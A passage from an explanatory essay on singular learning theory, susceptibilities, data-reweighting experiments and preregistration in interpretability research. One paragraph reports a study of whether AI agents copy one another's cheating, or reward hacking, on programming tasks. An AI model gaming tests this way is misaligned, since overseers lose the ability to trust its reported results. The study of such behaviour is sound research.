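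Before the transformer results came out, Murfet wrote that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in networks beyond toy models, although he thought it reasonable to be confident that they exist. He proposed looking for indirect evidence by estimating the LLC of the solutions before and after a transition seen in training. With enough data, the only real obstacle to a Bayesian counterpart of that transition is that the later solution might have a lower LLC than the earlier one. By that standard, LM1 and LR2 are encouraging, but LR3 and LR4 are not.

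In a review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy praised the agenda as one of the few that try to understand deep learning directly, but identified two missing pieces. The first is the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD. Exact Bayesian inference on a large network requires too much computation for any computer, so a theory of it may not describe what a practical algorithm does. Kosoy suggested replacing it in the theory with SGD or another feasible procedure, such as a random sampler that approaches the posterior over time, and looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long the approach takes. Such a quantity might address when a network reaches a solution around which the posterior is already concentrated, which the free energy formula leaves out of LR3. The second missing piece is an account of what distinguishes neural networks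 from singular models in general.

In 2025, Hoogland described the method in three steps. Researchers first model SGD as an idealised Bayesian process. They then use singular learning theory to derive predictions and measuring tools for that process. Finally, they apply these to networks trained by SGD to discover and interpret new developmental phenomena. Hoogland equated the phenomena researchers hoped to discover with Bayesian phase transitions. In 2023 this was the conjecture to be tested, but in the 2025 account it is part of the first step, so a stage found this way cannot be independent evidence for it.

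## Unpredicted findings and deliberate interventions

Researchers in singular learning theory also use its measuring tools to find structures nobody had predicted and, more recently, to choose training data that should change a network in a particular way. Finding an unpredicted structure may show that a tool works without showing that the theory behind it is true, but an intervention can test the theory if the researchers calculate what to change before they retrain the network.

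### The multigram circuit

The LLC gives one number for a whole network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) refined it in two ways. For the weight-refined LLC, the sampler moves only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code. They applied both to the two-layer language model in which Hoogland's group had found five stages.

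The model has 16 attention heads, and the weight-refined LLC of each traces a curve over training. A clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads by function. Two are previous-token heads, one is a current-token head, two are induction heads, and eleven mostly memorise multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may contain gaps. Wang and colleagues expected a multigram head to have a lower LLC on code, where its sequences are rare, and an induction head to have a higher one, because code repeats itself. Both expectations held, but they were based on knowledge of what the heads do and drew little on Watanabe's theorem.

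A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams, but complex ones may require heads in both layers of a two-layer transformer to cooperate. Wang and colleagues reasoned that any such cooperation would begin around stage LM3 and might displace simple multigrams the heads had already learned. To track the simple ones, they measured the LLC on the predictions of a one-layer transformer. Relative to the LLC on ordinary text, it fell most in a group that included the first-layer multigram heads. This result, which led to the main discovery, was unexpected because switching those heads off damaged multigram prediction throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads had started passing information to multigram heads in the second layer.

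They then checked the proposal without using the LLC. At step 8,500, switching off one first-layer head mainly made the model worse at predicting words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By step 50,000, it mainly made the model worse at predicting closing brackets, as did switching off a particular second-layer head. Corrupting only the input that this second-layer head received from the first-layer multigram heads made the model worse at closing nested brackets, starting at about the expected point in training. By the end of training, the same corruption had little effect on brackets that were not nested. These checks could easily have failed, so they are good evidence that the circuit exists. But a failure would have counted against the proposed circuit, not against singular learning theory.

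### Susceptibilities and the spacing fin

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a more detailed tool, the susceptibility. In physics, this is a measure of how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence, such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small change in the data, and what responds is the local posterior, the cloud of weight settings that the sampler visits around a trained network. For an attention head C and a token y in context x,

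χ = −Cov(overall loss when only C varies, loss on y in context x − overall loss),

where the covariance is taken over the cloud. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less probable, so the head probably helps to predict y. A positive value suggests that the head works against y. Up to a constant, the susceptibility is also the rate at which the head's refined LLC changes as y becomes more common in that context.

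Baker and colleagues first tested the tool on a structure they already knew. They calculated the susceptibility of every head to many tokens and ran a principal component analysis on each layer. The first component was nearly uniform across heads. The second separated the induction circuit from the other heads in four separately trained models. Eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so the right split would rarely occur by chance. But the match is exact only because the researchers count the current-token head as part of the circuit, which is usually described as including only previous-token and induction heads.

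Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, then looked for structures they did not know about. They plotted the susceptibilities of 260,000 tokens using UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep near neighbours together. During training, a fin made of spaces, tabs and line breaks grew out of the main body of points. Tokens further along the fin tend to follow longer runs of spacing tokens, so the model seems to count them.

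UMAP can produce clusters that are not in the data, so Wang and colleagues varied its main setting over a wide range and dismissed anything that did not appear in every plot. All four models had a fin, although it detached from the body and later rejoined it in only some of them. The fin does not show up in a plot of the first three principal components, which account for 98.4% of the variance, so what sets it apart seems to lie in the remaining 1.6%. Nobody has worked out the mechanism behind the fin, and the link between such changes and the geometry of the loss is still a conjecture.

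### Whether a working instrument supports its theory

These discoveries arguably count in the theory's favour because researchers made them with measures derived from it. Watanabe defined the learning coefficient before attention heads existed. It would be surprising for a number derived from his mathematics to sort heads by function if that mathematics had no bearing on real networks. Some simpler measures also fail to do the same job. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities were barely correlated with the loss on each token, or with the change in that loss after switching off a head. In the 2024 study of attention heads, Wang and colleagues tried the Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. It did not detect the boundary between LM2 and LM3 and was too noisy on code to be useful.

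But an instrument can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Chemists measured temperatures accurately while many of them believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Similarly, the sampler explores the neighbourhood of whatever weights training has reached, and the results can be informative however SGD got there. These discoveries therefore do not test whether SGD finds the solutions that the posterior favours. Vaintrob also argues that they do not depend on singularities.

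Simpler measures also showed some of the same differences between heads. The Hessian trace partly separated the types. Resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the LLC did. Ablation was also better than the LLC at singling out one head that, early in training, attended to the spaces in the preceding text. A researcher who investigated that head might have discovered the model's special treatment of spaces without plotting the fin.

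The sampler's settings explain part of this overlap, because the spring makes the estimator undercount directions with low curvature. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30 and the spring's strength to 200. With these settings, a direction whose curvature h is well below 7 adds only about 0.075h to the estimated LLC, assuming the loss is roughly quadratic. If all directions were this shallow, the estimate would be about 0.075 times the Hessian trace. It differs from that multiple mainly because of steep directions, each of which can add no more than ½.

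In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in the language model Pythia-14M, and half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders. This suggests that the clusters are real, but it also means that a method with no connection to the posterior can find many of them.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* provides a more practical comparison, using a transformer trained on 16 × 16 grids in which the occupied squares always include a connected path from bottom to top. In some grids about 35% of the squares were likely to be occupied, and in others up to 60%. Some squares are critical, meaning that the path can't be completed without them. Susceptibilities measured at these squares suggested that the model would learn about paths more easily from sparser grids. The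 researchers then retrained the model on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids, and it did learn to complete paths faster from the sparse ones.

They also checked whether simpler measures would have led to the same choice of data. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient would have. But the dot product of the gradient of the loss on grids of a given density with the gradient of the loss at critical squares ranked the densities consistently throughout training, although less cleanly than the susceptibility did. This is expected because, if small random changes to the weights are equally large in all directions, the covariance between two losses is roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients. The successful choice of data is therefore only weak evidence for the theory behind susceptibilities.

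Their second experiment used a model that simulates colliding particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to collision forces changed sign just as the model learned to handle collisions, while the whole model's susceptibility stayed flat. The researchers had a good reason to focus on the heads, since only they carry information between particles, but it is unclear whether they made that choice before seeing both curves.

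Nobody has tested whether a simpler measure would have revealed the multigram circuit or the spacing fin. The published Hessian results cover ordinary text and code, but not the one-layer model's predictions, which gave the first sign of the circuit. *Embryology of a Language Model* compares different ways of plotting susceptibilities, but doesn't compare susceptibilities with other measures.

### Running the calculation backwards

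In January 2026, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to decide how to change a network, a method they call patterning. They start from the equation

dμ = χ dh,

where dh lists small changes to the weight given to each kind of data, χ is the table of susceptibilities, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the network's components. To produce a chosen change, they solve the equation in the other direction:

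dh = χ⁺ dμ(target).

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. If several changes to the data would have the desired effect, it selects the smallest.

Suppose giving code 1% more weight raises a measure of head A by 3 and the same measure of head B by 1, while giving legal text 1% more weight raises A by 1 and B by 2. To raise A by 5 without changing B, a researcher can give code 2% more weight and legal text 1% less.

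An intervention like this can be a severe test even if nobody registers it in advance. The calculation determines the new training data, so researchers must finish it before there is a result to fit it to. If the theory is wrong, the calculation will probably select an irrelevant change to the data, and the network will not respond as intended. The test is more severe if the calculation also gives the size of the effect and rules out side effects, since the direction of the effect alone may be right by luck.

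The test is still weaker if the right change was obvious without the theory, or if the researchers tried several interventions and reported only the one that worked.

### Speeding up and preventing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit. The second principal component tracks this circuit, so by the equation, they should reweight tokens in proportion to their scores on that component. Tokens in repeated sequences have strongly negative scores. Giving these tokens more weight in the loss should make the circuit form sooner, and giving them less should delay or prevent it.

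They scored enough text for about 4,000 training steps, which took roughly 500 times as much computation as training the original model. They then trained new models on this text for about 20,000 steps, going through it several times. Depending on the setting, tokens with scores below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the rest received weights in between. They trained four models for each setting and used those with a weight of 1 throughout as the baseline.

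With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while baseline models usually had one. The second component's share of the variance, which Wang and Murfet treat as a sign of the circuit, fell from 3.0% to 1.0% in a suppressed model but did not rise in the amplified models (2.9% and 2.2%).

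The predicted direction was right each time, but it was easy to guess. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, so a network that is never penalised for mispredicting those sequences should be unlikely to form them. Researchers could have found most of these tokens by searching for repeated pairs, which is how Baker and colleagues had already defined induction patterns. The only baseline was ordinary training. A comparison with models reweighted using the simpler search would have shown whether susceptibilities added anything.

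The experiment also departed from the calculation. Wang and Murfet chose the weights and cut-offs themselves. They did not change the weights of tokens with positive scores, although the equation would have changed them in the opposite direction. The equation describes how the posterior around a trained network responds to a tiny change in the data, but they made large changes and trained new networks from scratch.

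### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second experiment is a much better test of the theory. It uses a task that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a network decides whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

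Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. If SGD follows the posterior, changing the data to raise one rule's LLC relative to the other's should influence which rule SGD finds.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of networks to 1,024 training strings. They averaged them separately over the three networks that most clearly checked nesting and the three that most clearly counted. Under some simplifying assumptions, the equation implies that each string's weight should change in proportion to the gap between its two averages. "Almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, were at one extreme. "Almost equal" strings, in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and the nesting is wrong for much of the string, were at the other. Wang and Murfet generated thousands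 more strings of both kinds and trained 100 networks on each of three datasets.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on LLCs | Average share of omitted strings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise the LLC of nesting | Nesting rose, counting barely changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise the LLC of counting | Both fell, nesting much further | 0.497 |

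The networks shifted in the intended direction both times. With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The shift in the other direction was smaller, but it would still be at least 2.7 standard errors if the runs were independent. The runs were not fully independent, because they combined ten random seeds with ten orderings of the data.

The LLC of counting was predicted to rise with more "almost equal" strings, but it fell. The theory still implies the right final result, because only the difference between the two LLCs matters. Wang and Murfet offered two explanations after seeing the results. They suggest that their changes to the data were too large for an equation that assumes infinitesimal ones, and they attribute the smaller final shift to "almost equal" strings already being more common in the original data.

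This is the most direct evidence so far that SGD's choice between solutions follows the LLC, but there is a simpler explanation. Both kinds of added string are two brackets away from having equal numbers, so they should be about equally hard for a network that counts. They differ in difficulty for a network that checks nesting, because an "almost equal" string usually goes wrong well before the end, while an "almost nested" one goes wrong only at the last two brackets. Adding strings that are hard for one rule may push networks towards the other, whether or not SGD follows the posterior. This would also explain why the LLC changed mainly for nesting in both datasets, although it is also an after-the-fact explanation. Choosing strings by a simpler measure of difficulty, such as the difference in loss between the two groups of networks, would help tell the explanations apart.

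### What the researchers settled beforehand

The susceptibilities came from networks that already existed, so Wang and Murfet must have measured them before retraining. Baker and colleagues had also linked the second component to the induction circuit in April 2025. But Wang and Murfet designed the bracket datasets after inspecting the most extreme strings. Of the strings that favoured nesting, the most extreme were correctly nested, but Wang and Murfet used incorrect ones that were nearly as extreme and easier to interpret. They also chose to add two copies of each "almost nested" string and four of each "almost equal" one.

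They changed the fins without inverting any susceptibilities. Shortening runs of spaces in the training text broke up the spacing fin. Replacing about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets produced a new bracket fin, as they had expected by analogy with the spacing fin. These results support the idea that the fins reflect counting, but they do not test the equation.

| Result | Basis | Class |
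|---|---|---|
| Multigram circuit | An unexpected fall in refined LLCs | Unpredicted finding |
| Induction heads have higher LLCs on code, multigram heads lower | What each head does | Undated derivation |
| The second component separates the induction circuit | A circuit the researchers already knew | Conditional fit, given the choice of component and the broader definition of the circuit |
| Spacing fin | Inspection of plots | Unpredicted finding |
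| Sparse grids make paths easier to learn | Susceptibilities at critical squares | Undated derivation |
| A sign change marks the learning of collisions | Susceptibilities of attention heads | Conditional fit if the researchers chose the heads after seeing both curves, otherwise an undated derivation |
| Long runs of brackets produce a new fin | Analogy with the spacing fin | Undated prediction from an earlier finding, not from the theory |
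| Reweighting tokens speeds up or prevents induction heads | Inverted susceptibilities | Undated derivation of the direction only |
| New bracket strings change which rule networks learn | Inverted susceptibilities | Undated derivation of the direction only |
| "Almost equal" strings raise the LLC of counting | Inverted susceptibilities | Undated derivation that failed |

Wang and Murfet do not report how many datasets, weights or cut-offs they tried, and no known document records their expectations before the retraining. Unreported attempts would matter little for the first bracket dataset, because all 100 networks shifted to counting, which is very unlikely to be luck. They would matter more for the second dataset, where the shift was modest and the researchers had more choices about which strings to add and how many.

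## What preregistration would fix in these experiments

Preregistering a study means writing down its plan before seeing the results, in a dated document that nobody can secretly change. If Wang and Murfet had preregistered their bracket experiment, readers would know how many datasets they meant to try and what they expected from each. Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted timestamp a plan and let its author keep it private until the study is ready. In a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan and accept or reject the paper before anyone runs the experiment, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. Preregistration had already spread through psychology, medicine and economics when Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) proposed a version for machine learning in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*.

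Preregistration covers three aims that a researcher can pursue separately. The first is to record a prediction, which only requires publishing a dated derivation, even if it leaves open how to measure the result. The second is to fix the analysis in advance by committing to particular layers, settings and thresholds, which is possible even without a theory to test. The third is transparency, which means showing readers everything the researcher tried, including what failed, and requires no plan.

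The July 2023 plan for developmental interpretability recorded a prediction but did not fix an analysis, so researchers could decide later what counted as a stage. In the Random-Random-XOR experiment, Shai and colleagues combined activations from all the layers only after the last layer alone had failed to show the predicted geometry. A dated derivation of the belief states would not have removed the doubt about that choice of layers.

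### How free choices produce matches

Suppose a researcher can look for belief states in any of five layers and process the activations in any of four ways. Suppose also that the theory is false, but each of the 20 combinations has a 5% chance of seeming to match it. If the combinations are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 64%, as in Mayo's example of twenty comparisons.

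Real choices are not independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and a false match in one makes a false match in the next more likely. If the five layers always agreed, only four independent chances would remain, and the chance of at least one false match would fall to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If all 20 combinations always agreed, it would be 5%. Dependence can also push the chance above 64%. If no two combinations could match falsely at the same time, their chances would add up to 100%. A small-scale example is a researcher who would count either a rise or a fall in the same curve as support, since the two can't happen together.

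A researcher can benefit from these choices without trying them all. Someone who tests the last layer, finds a match and stops has run one analysis. But if they would have tested other layers after a failure, the chance of a false match is still higher than 5%.

Researchers can commit to a single combination, or allow all 20 but judge each by a test that a false theory would pass only 0.25% of the time. The second option keeps the total chance of a false theory passing at or below 5%, however the choices depend on one another. Corrections also involve choices. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compared language models with vision models, using the similarity of whichever pair of layers matched best. Across three sizes of the LLaMA-1 model, one common measure of similarity tended to rise with size (a trend of 0.68). After a correction for how well the best pair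 would match if the inputs were paired at random, it tended to fall (−0.85). Three sizes are too few to establish either trend, but the reversal shows that researchers should choose the correction in advance too.

### Attempts in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they held back. Hofman and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because researchers can still choose which problem to report. Their example is an earlier study of how widely posts spread on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do, while a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first.

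The preregistration template has two parts. Before training, the researcher records the research question, the outcome, the inputs, the training and test data, the measure of success and the baselines. After training but before testing, the researcher adds the final model and its settings, any changes to the earlier answers, and whether anyone has already looked at the test data.

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the template to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, choosing from 12 possible outcomes. Several students had to be reminded to commit to a choice. One kept to the registered method of filling in missing answers even after coming to prefer another. When asked what they would do if the test accuracy disappointed them, three of the six said they would go back to the test data, though they had just completed a form meant to prevent that. The study had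 no comparison group, so it cannot show that preregistration makes results more reliable, but it does show that a form alone does not remove the temptation to reuse test data.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had already tried registered reports, a stricter form of preregistration in which reviewers accept proposals before the experiments are run, at a 2020 workshop. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* describes the workshop as a response to incentives that reward record scores and leave failures unpublished, so that other groups repeat them. PMLR, a series of conference proceedings, published papers from the workshop. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, made the same case for a second edition in December 2021, and no later edition is known. Hofman and colleagues note that registered reports are hard to organise because they require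 teams of qualified reviewers, whereas anyone can get a plan timestamped.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating on programming tasks. Before each one, Vaid fixed the sample size, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a range for each predicted result. Running them in sequence let Vaid improve the methods along the way. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that the automatic detector flagged were really cheats. Vaid revised the detector, and in the next six experiments the figure was at least 99.4%.

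Vaid stored the protocols in the project's repository and will release them with the published article, so outsiders cannot yet check them. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) likewise uses "pre-registered" for local files with a recorded date and hash, a short code computed from a file. A hash can reveal later edits because almost any change to the file changes the code, but it does not prove the date unless somebody else received it at the time. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of the software around a language model, registered its plan with OSF, which provides an outside date.

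### Preregistered interpretability studies

No known experiment on belief states or the LLC was preregistered, but several other studies of neural network internals were. Their records show that the benefit of preregistration depends heavily on what the researcher registers.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether adding a fixed vector to a language model's activations makes it perform a task, such as putting a verb into the past tense. Before running anything, Nadaf recorded an expected accuracy range for each of 12 tasks. The range for past tense was 0.35 to 0.55, but the six models scored between 0.82 and 0.98. Nadaf expected almost no success at capitalising words, but one model reached 0.865. Without the recorded ranges, these scores would have looked simply like successes. However, Nadaf reports the best accuracy over every layer and at least eight strengths of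 the added vector, so comparing the scores with the ranges is fair only if the ranges were meant for that maximum.

Preregistering a threshold does little if the researcher can still change what it measures. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical tests for an explanation of a small transformer that reads brackets. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of altering parts of the network. The original prediction method gave negative correlations in three of five networks. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions must equal the measurements by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding, and the correlation rose above 0.9995. McCann describes this pass as a check on the arithmetic. When the same method was used to predict effects in separately trained networks, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

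*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which looks for intermediate values inside language models, shows how a registered threshold can keep too small a gain from being counted as a success. One measured gain was 6.4 percentage points, below the required 8.25, so the paper marks that result as unclear. It also labels every other analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or run under a rule written before the result.

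The study by Shi and colleagues is the closest parallel to the two programs because it tests theorems. One theorem, about networks that learn by comparing pairs of inputs, implies that two training objectives can lead to the same ranking of the distances between inputs while stretching those distances differently. All nine registered tests passed in a small model that met the theorem's conditions, but the registered prediction failed in image networks that did not meet them. In singular learning theory and computational mechanics, bridging assumptions are supposed to extend the theorems to networks that do not meet their conditions. Shi and colleagues had stated beforehand what result would count as a failure.

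### An example registration for belief states

A registration for Random-Random-XOR could fit on one page. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | A linear map recovers the arrangement of the 36 belief states from all the layers joined |
| Process | Attach the probability tables and the 36 calculated belief states |
| Networks | Train four-layer transformers with seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on until ten come within 5% of the lowest possible loss; report the others separately |
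| Layer rule | Join the activations after each of the four layers; no other combination counts |
| Regression | Ridge regression with a stated penalty; equal weight for each belief state; fit on 27 belief states and test on the other nine, in four rounds |
| Baselines | The same networks before training; the correct next-token probabilities; the last three tokens; 1,000 random reassignments of belief states to groups of contexts |
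| Threshold | Pass if R² on the unseen belief states is at least 0.8, and at least 0.1 above every baseline, in eight or more networks; fail if in fewer than five; otherwise unclear |

(For the random reassignments, the baseline is the value that only 1% of them exceed.)

The most important commitment is to test the map on belief states not used to fit it. With at least 257 coefficients for each probability, the map could send 27 groups of activations almost anywhere. But it would be unlikely to place nine unseen groups correctly unless the network arranged them as the theory implies, so a network that merely kept 36 kinds of context apart should fail the test.

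The preregistration should describe the regression in this much detail because reasonable researchers set it up differently. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reanalysed the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained, using sequences of up to eight tokens instead of ten and weighting each by its probability. The three eight-token sequences that repeat a single token then have about 13% of the weight among the 6,561 sequences of that length, compared with 0.05% under equal weighting. The paper also argues that regression without a penalty on large coefficients favours directions that behave wrongly when a researcher intervenes on them, which is a reason to register ridge regression and its penalty.

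The baselines help avoid giving too much credit to training or to the theory. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports that in its easier tests an untrained transformer already showed nearly the same transitions between states as the trained one. The baseline that remembers only recent tokens follows Balcells and colleagues, who use such models to represent a network that predicts well without tracking beliefs. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a language model's activations revealed the belief states of a hidden eight-state process, but a control model that had seen the same eight states just as often scored only about 0.08 lower in R², a small difference that a threshold on R² alone would not have shown.

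Researchers should also check whether the test would fail when the geometry is missing. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends trying a method on systems whose design is known. Goldstein's hand-built transformer is ideal for this because it predicts perfectly without storing the belief states linearly. If it passed the registered test, then passing would not be evidence that a network has the geometry.

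### An example registration for the LLC

Singular learning theory does not predict when a transformer will enter a new stage, so the claim preregistered in the second example is about the LLC as a measuring instrument.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Stage boundaries found with the LLC lie closer to three named changes in behaviour than random boundaries do |
| Networks | The two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, with ten new seeds, all reported |
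| Sampler | nβ = 22 and spring strength 100; state the step size, the number of steps and the number discarded, all set on two pilot networks that the test excludes; repeat with spring strengths of 50 and 200 |
| Definition of a stage | Estimate the LLC at 200 checkpoints evenly spaced in log time and smooth with a stated width; place a boundary wherever the slope is flattest and below 5% of its steepest value |
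| Named changes | The model comes closest to pure bigram prediction; its previous-token score reaches half its final value; its induction score does the same |
| Baselines | 10,000 random sets with the same number of boundaries; boundaries from the Hessian trace under the same rule |
| Threshold | Pass if the average distance from each change to the nearest boundary is smaller than in 95% of the random sets, and smaller than for the Hessian trace, in eight or more networks; fail if in fewer than five; otherwise unclear |

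The LLC estimate depends on the sampler's settings, so others couldn't repeat the procedure from the statement "we estimated the LLC" alone. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a version of the sampler that adapts its step sizes, so two groups could use the same numbers in the formula and still run different samplers. Running the sampler at the additional spring strengths would let readers see whether the boundaries move when that setting changes.

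Using ten seeds protects against luck in a single training run, but not against a coincidence that all ten networks share. If the LLC happened to flatten near step 900 for reasons unrelated to bigrams, it would probably do so with every seed. A stronger test would also change the training data or network size so that the named changes came at different times. The prediction would then hold only if the boundaries moved with them.

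### Objections

The networks in these experiments can be so small that a researcher could train one privately, see the result, and then register it as a prediction. Requiring new seeds would not help much, because a result that appears with every seed will appear with the new ones too. It would be better to register a program that calculates the belief states for any machine, and then let an outsider choose the machines. A researcher could still test the theory privately on a hundred machines first, but if it worked on all of them, there would be no failures to conceal. Private testing is also less practical when an experiment is expensive, as Wang and Murfet's reweighting of tokens was.

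Private trials do little harm if researchers disclose them. Shi and colleagues trained 4,352 networks for one of their experiments and report that 1,984 of them were pilots. But no registry can stop a dishonest researcher. A student in the study by Hofman and colleagues pointed out that people could depart from a registered plan without anyone noticing.

Another objection is that registration does little for a weak theory. Hofman and colleagues accept that a well-registered study can still address a poor question. If a theory implies only that networks learn in stages, a registered success will be as unimpressive as an unregistered one. Registration can still expose the weakness before the result arrives, because researchers have to state what would count as failure. If Hoogland and colleagues had written down in 2023 whether a stage in which both the loss and the LLC fall counts as a transition,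 the regression model's third stage would clearly have been either a failure of the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis or outside its scope.

Young research programs also need exploration, and preregistration allows it. Unplanned analysis led to the discovery of the multigram circuit and the spacing fin, which nobody could have registered in advance. One student worried that preregistration would have ruled out an earlier study of transformers, then realised that the study was exploratory and needed no registration. A researcher can explore in some networks, then register only the claim that will go into the abstract before testing it in others.

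The main drawback of preregistration is the effort it takes. Shi and colleagues list a dozen deviations from their plans and seven errors in the design of one registration. In one error, they predicted that networks would disagree about which inputs are nearest neighbours, although their theorem did not cover that measure. The networks agreed in all 96 pairs. Reporting such errors lets readers distinguish a failure of the theorem from a mistake in applying it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) takes a lighter approach, adding outcomes to the registered rules without editing the rules themselves.

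Researchers may also fear that a public plan will reveal their ideas to competitors. Registering the plan privately largely avoids this. The plan for the harness study was under an embargo, which its authors promised to lift when they posted the paper.

### Cheaper substitutes

Other safeguards can do part of the same work for less effort.

| Safeguard | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
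| Timestamped derivation | Whether the result shaped the prediction | Whether the result shaped the analysis |
| Released code | How the researcher obtained the published figures | How many other versions the researcher ran |
| Fresh seeds | Whether the analysis fits the quirks of one network | Whether it fits something irrelevant that all such networks share |
| Replication by outsiders | Whether the result depends on the original group | Whether the theory implied the result in advance |

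Before training the network in the original Mess3 experiment, Shai and colleagues could have posted the calculated fractal with a timestamp and written that they expected to find it in the last layer. This would have taken almost no extra work and documented the derivation as an advance prediction, although it would not have distinguished belief states from next-token probabilities. Hofman and colleagues suggest committing dated plans to a project's existing code repository, which would suit small groups well if the repository is public or an outsider keeps a copy.

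Researchers who study small networks can easily make new data by training another network from a fresh seed, whereas Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to help most where new data are hard to obtain. After trying all 20 combinations of layer and setting on five networks, a researcher can run the best one unchanged on five more. If the false matches came from quirks of the first five networks, the chance of another false match returns to 5%. Fresh seeds do not correct a mistake built into the process itself, such as the ambiguity of Mess3, because every seed reproduces it.

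Released materials let outsiders ask questions the original researchers did not. *Pretty Linear Liars* used the published Mess3 network to test whether changing the activations along the recovered directions changes the predictions correctly, which the 2024 study had not done. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) trained new networks on the same process and extended the experiment to study scale.

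An outside replication can also have some of the benefits of preregistration without a filed plan, because the expected result and the method are already in the original paper. This was the case for the 2025 replication of Random-Random-XOR. But replicators can still choose the architecture and the amount of training, and those who fail to reproduce the result may never publish.

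## Predictions the theories could fail

A registered forecast shows when a researcher committed to a claim, but not whether the claim could easily have been wrong. A useful test needs a result that is likely under one theory and unlikely under its rivals.

### How much a success is worth

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of a result if the theory describes trained networks correctly, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the theory after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The numbers below are illustrative.

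| Forecast | Probability if the theory is right | Probability if it is wrong | Ratio after a success | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss will have plateaus | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| A named stage will begin between steps 8,000 and 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.42 |

Suppose a reader initially gives the theory a 20% chance of being right. A successful forecast of plateaus raises this to 20.5%, and a successful forecast of the narrow range raises it to 75%. A failure would lower it by about the same amount in both cases, but the forecast of plateaus almost never fails.

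Widening the range makes the forecast more likely to succeed, but it also makes a success weaker evidence for the theory. If the range runs from step 3,000 to step 30,000, the two probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.50, and the ratio after a success drops to 1.8. The ratio also depends on which alternative the theory is compared with. If saddle-to-saddle dynamics gave the narrow range a probability of 0.60 too, a success would not favour either theory.

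Doubtful auxiliary assumptions make both success and failure weaker evidence about a theory. Suppose the narrow forecast relies on an LLC estimate that has only an even chance of being accurate, and an inaccurate estimate makes the forecast no better than chance. The probability of success under the theory then falls from 0.60 to 0.325. A success multiplies the odds by 6.5 instead of 12, and a failure multiplies them by 0.71 instead of 0.42.

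### Skalse's objection to the learning coefficient

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that the theory cannot explain why neural networks do well on new data. Many functions fit any small training set, and a learner's inductive bias determines which of them it tends to choose. For a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior and the map from parameters to functions. Skalse objects that Watanabe's general theorems give very little information about either.

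Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

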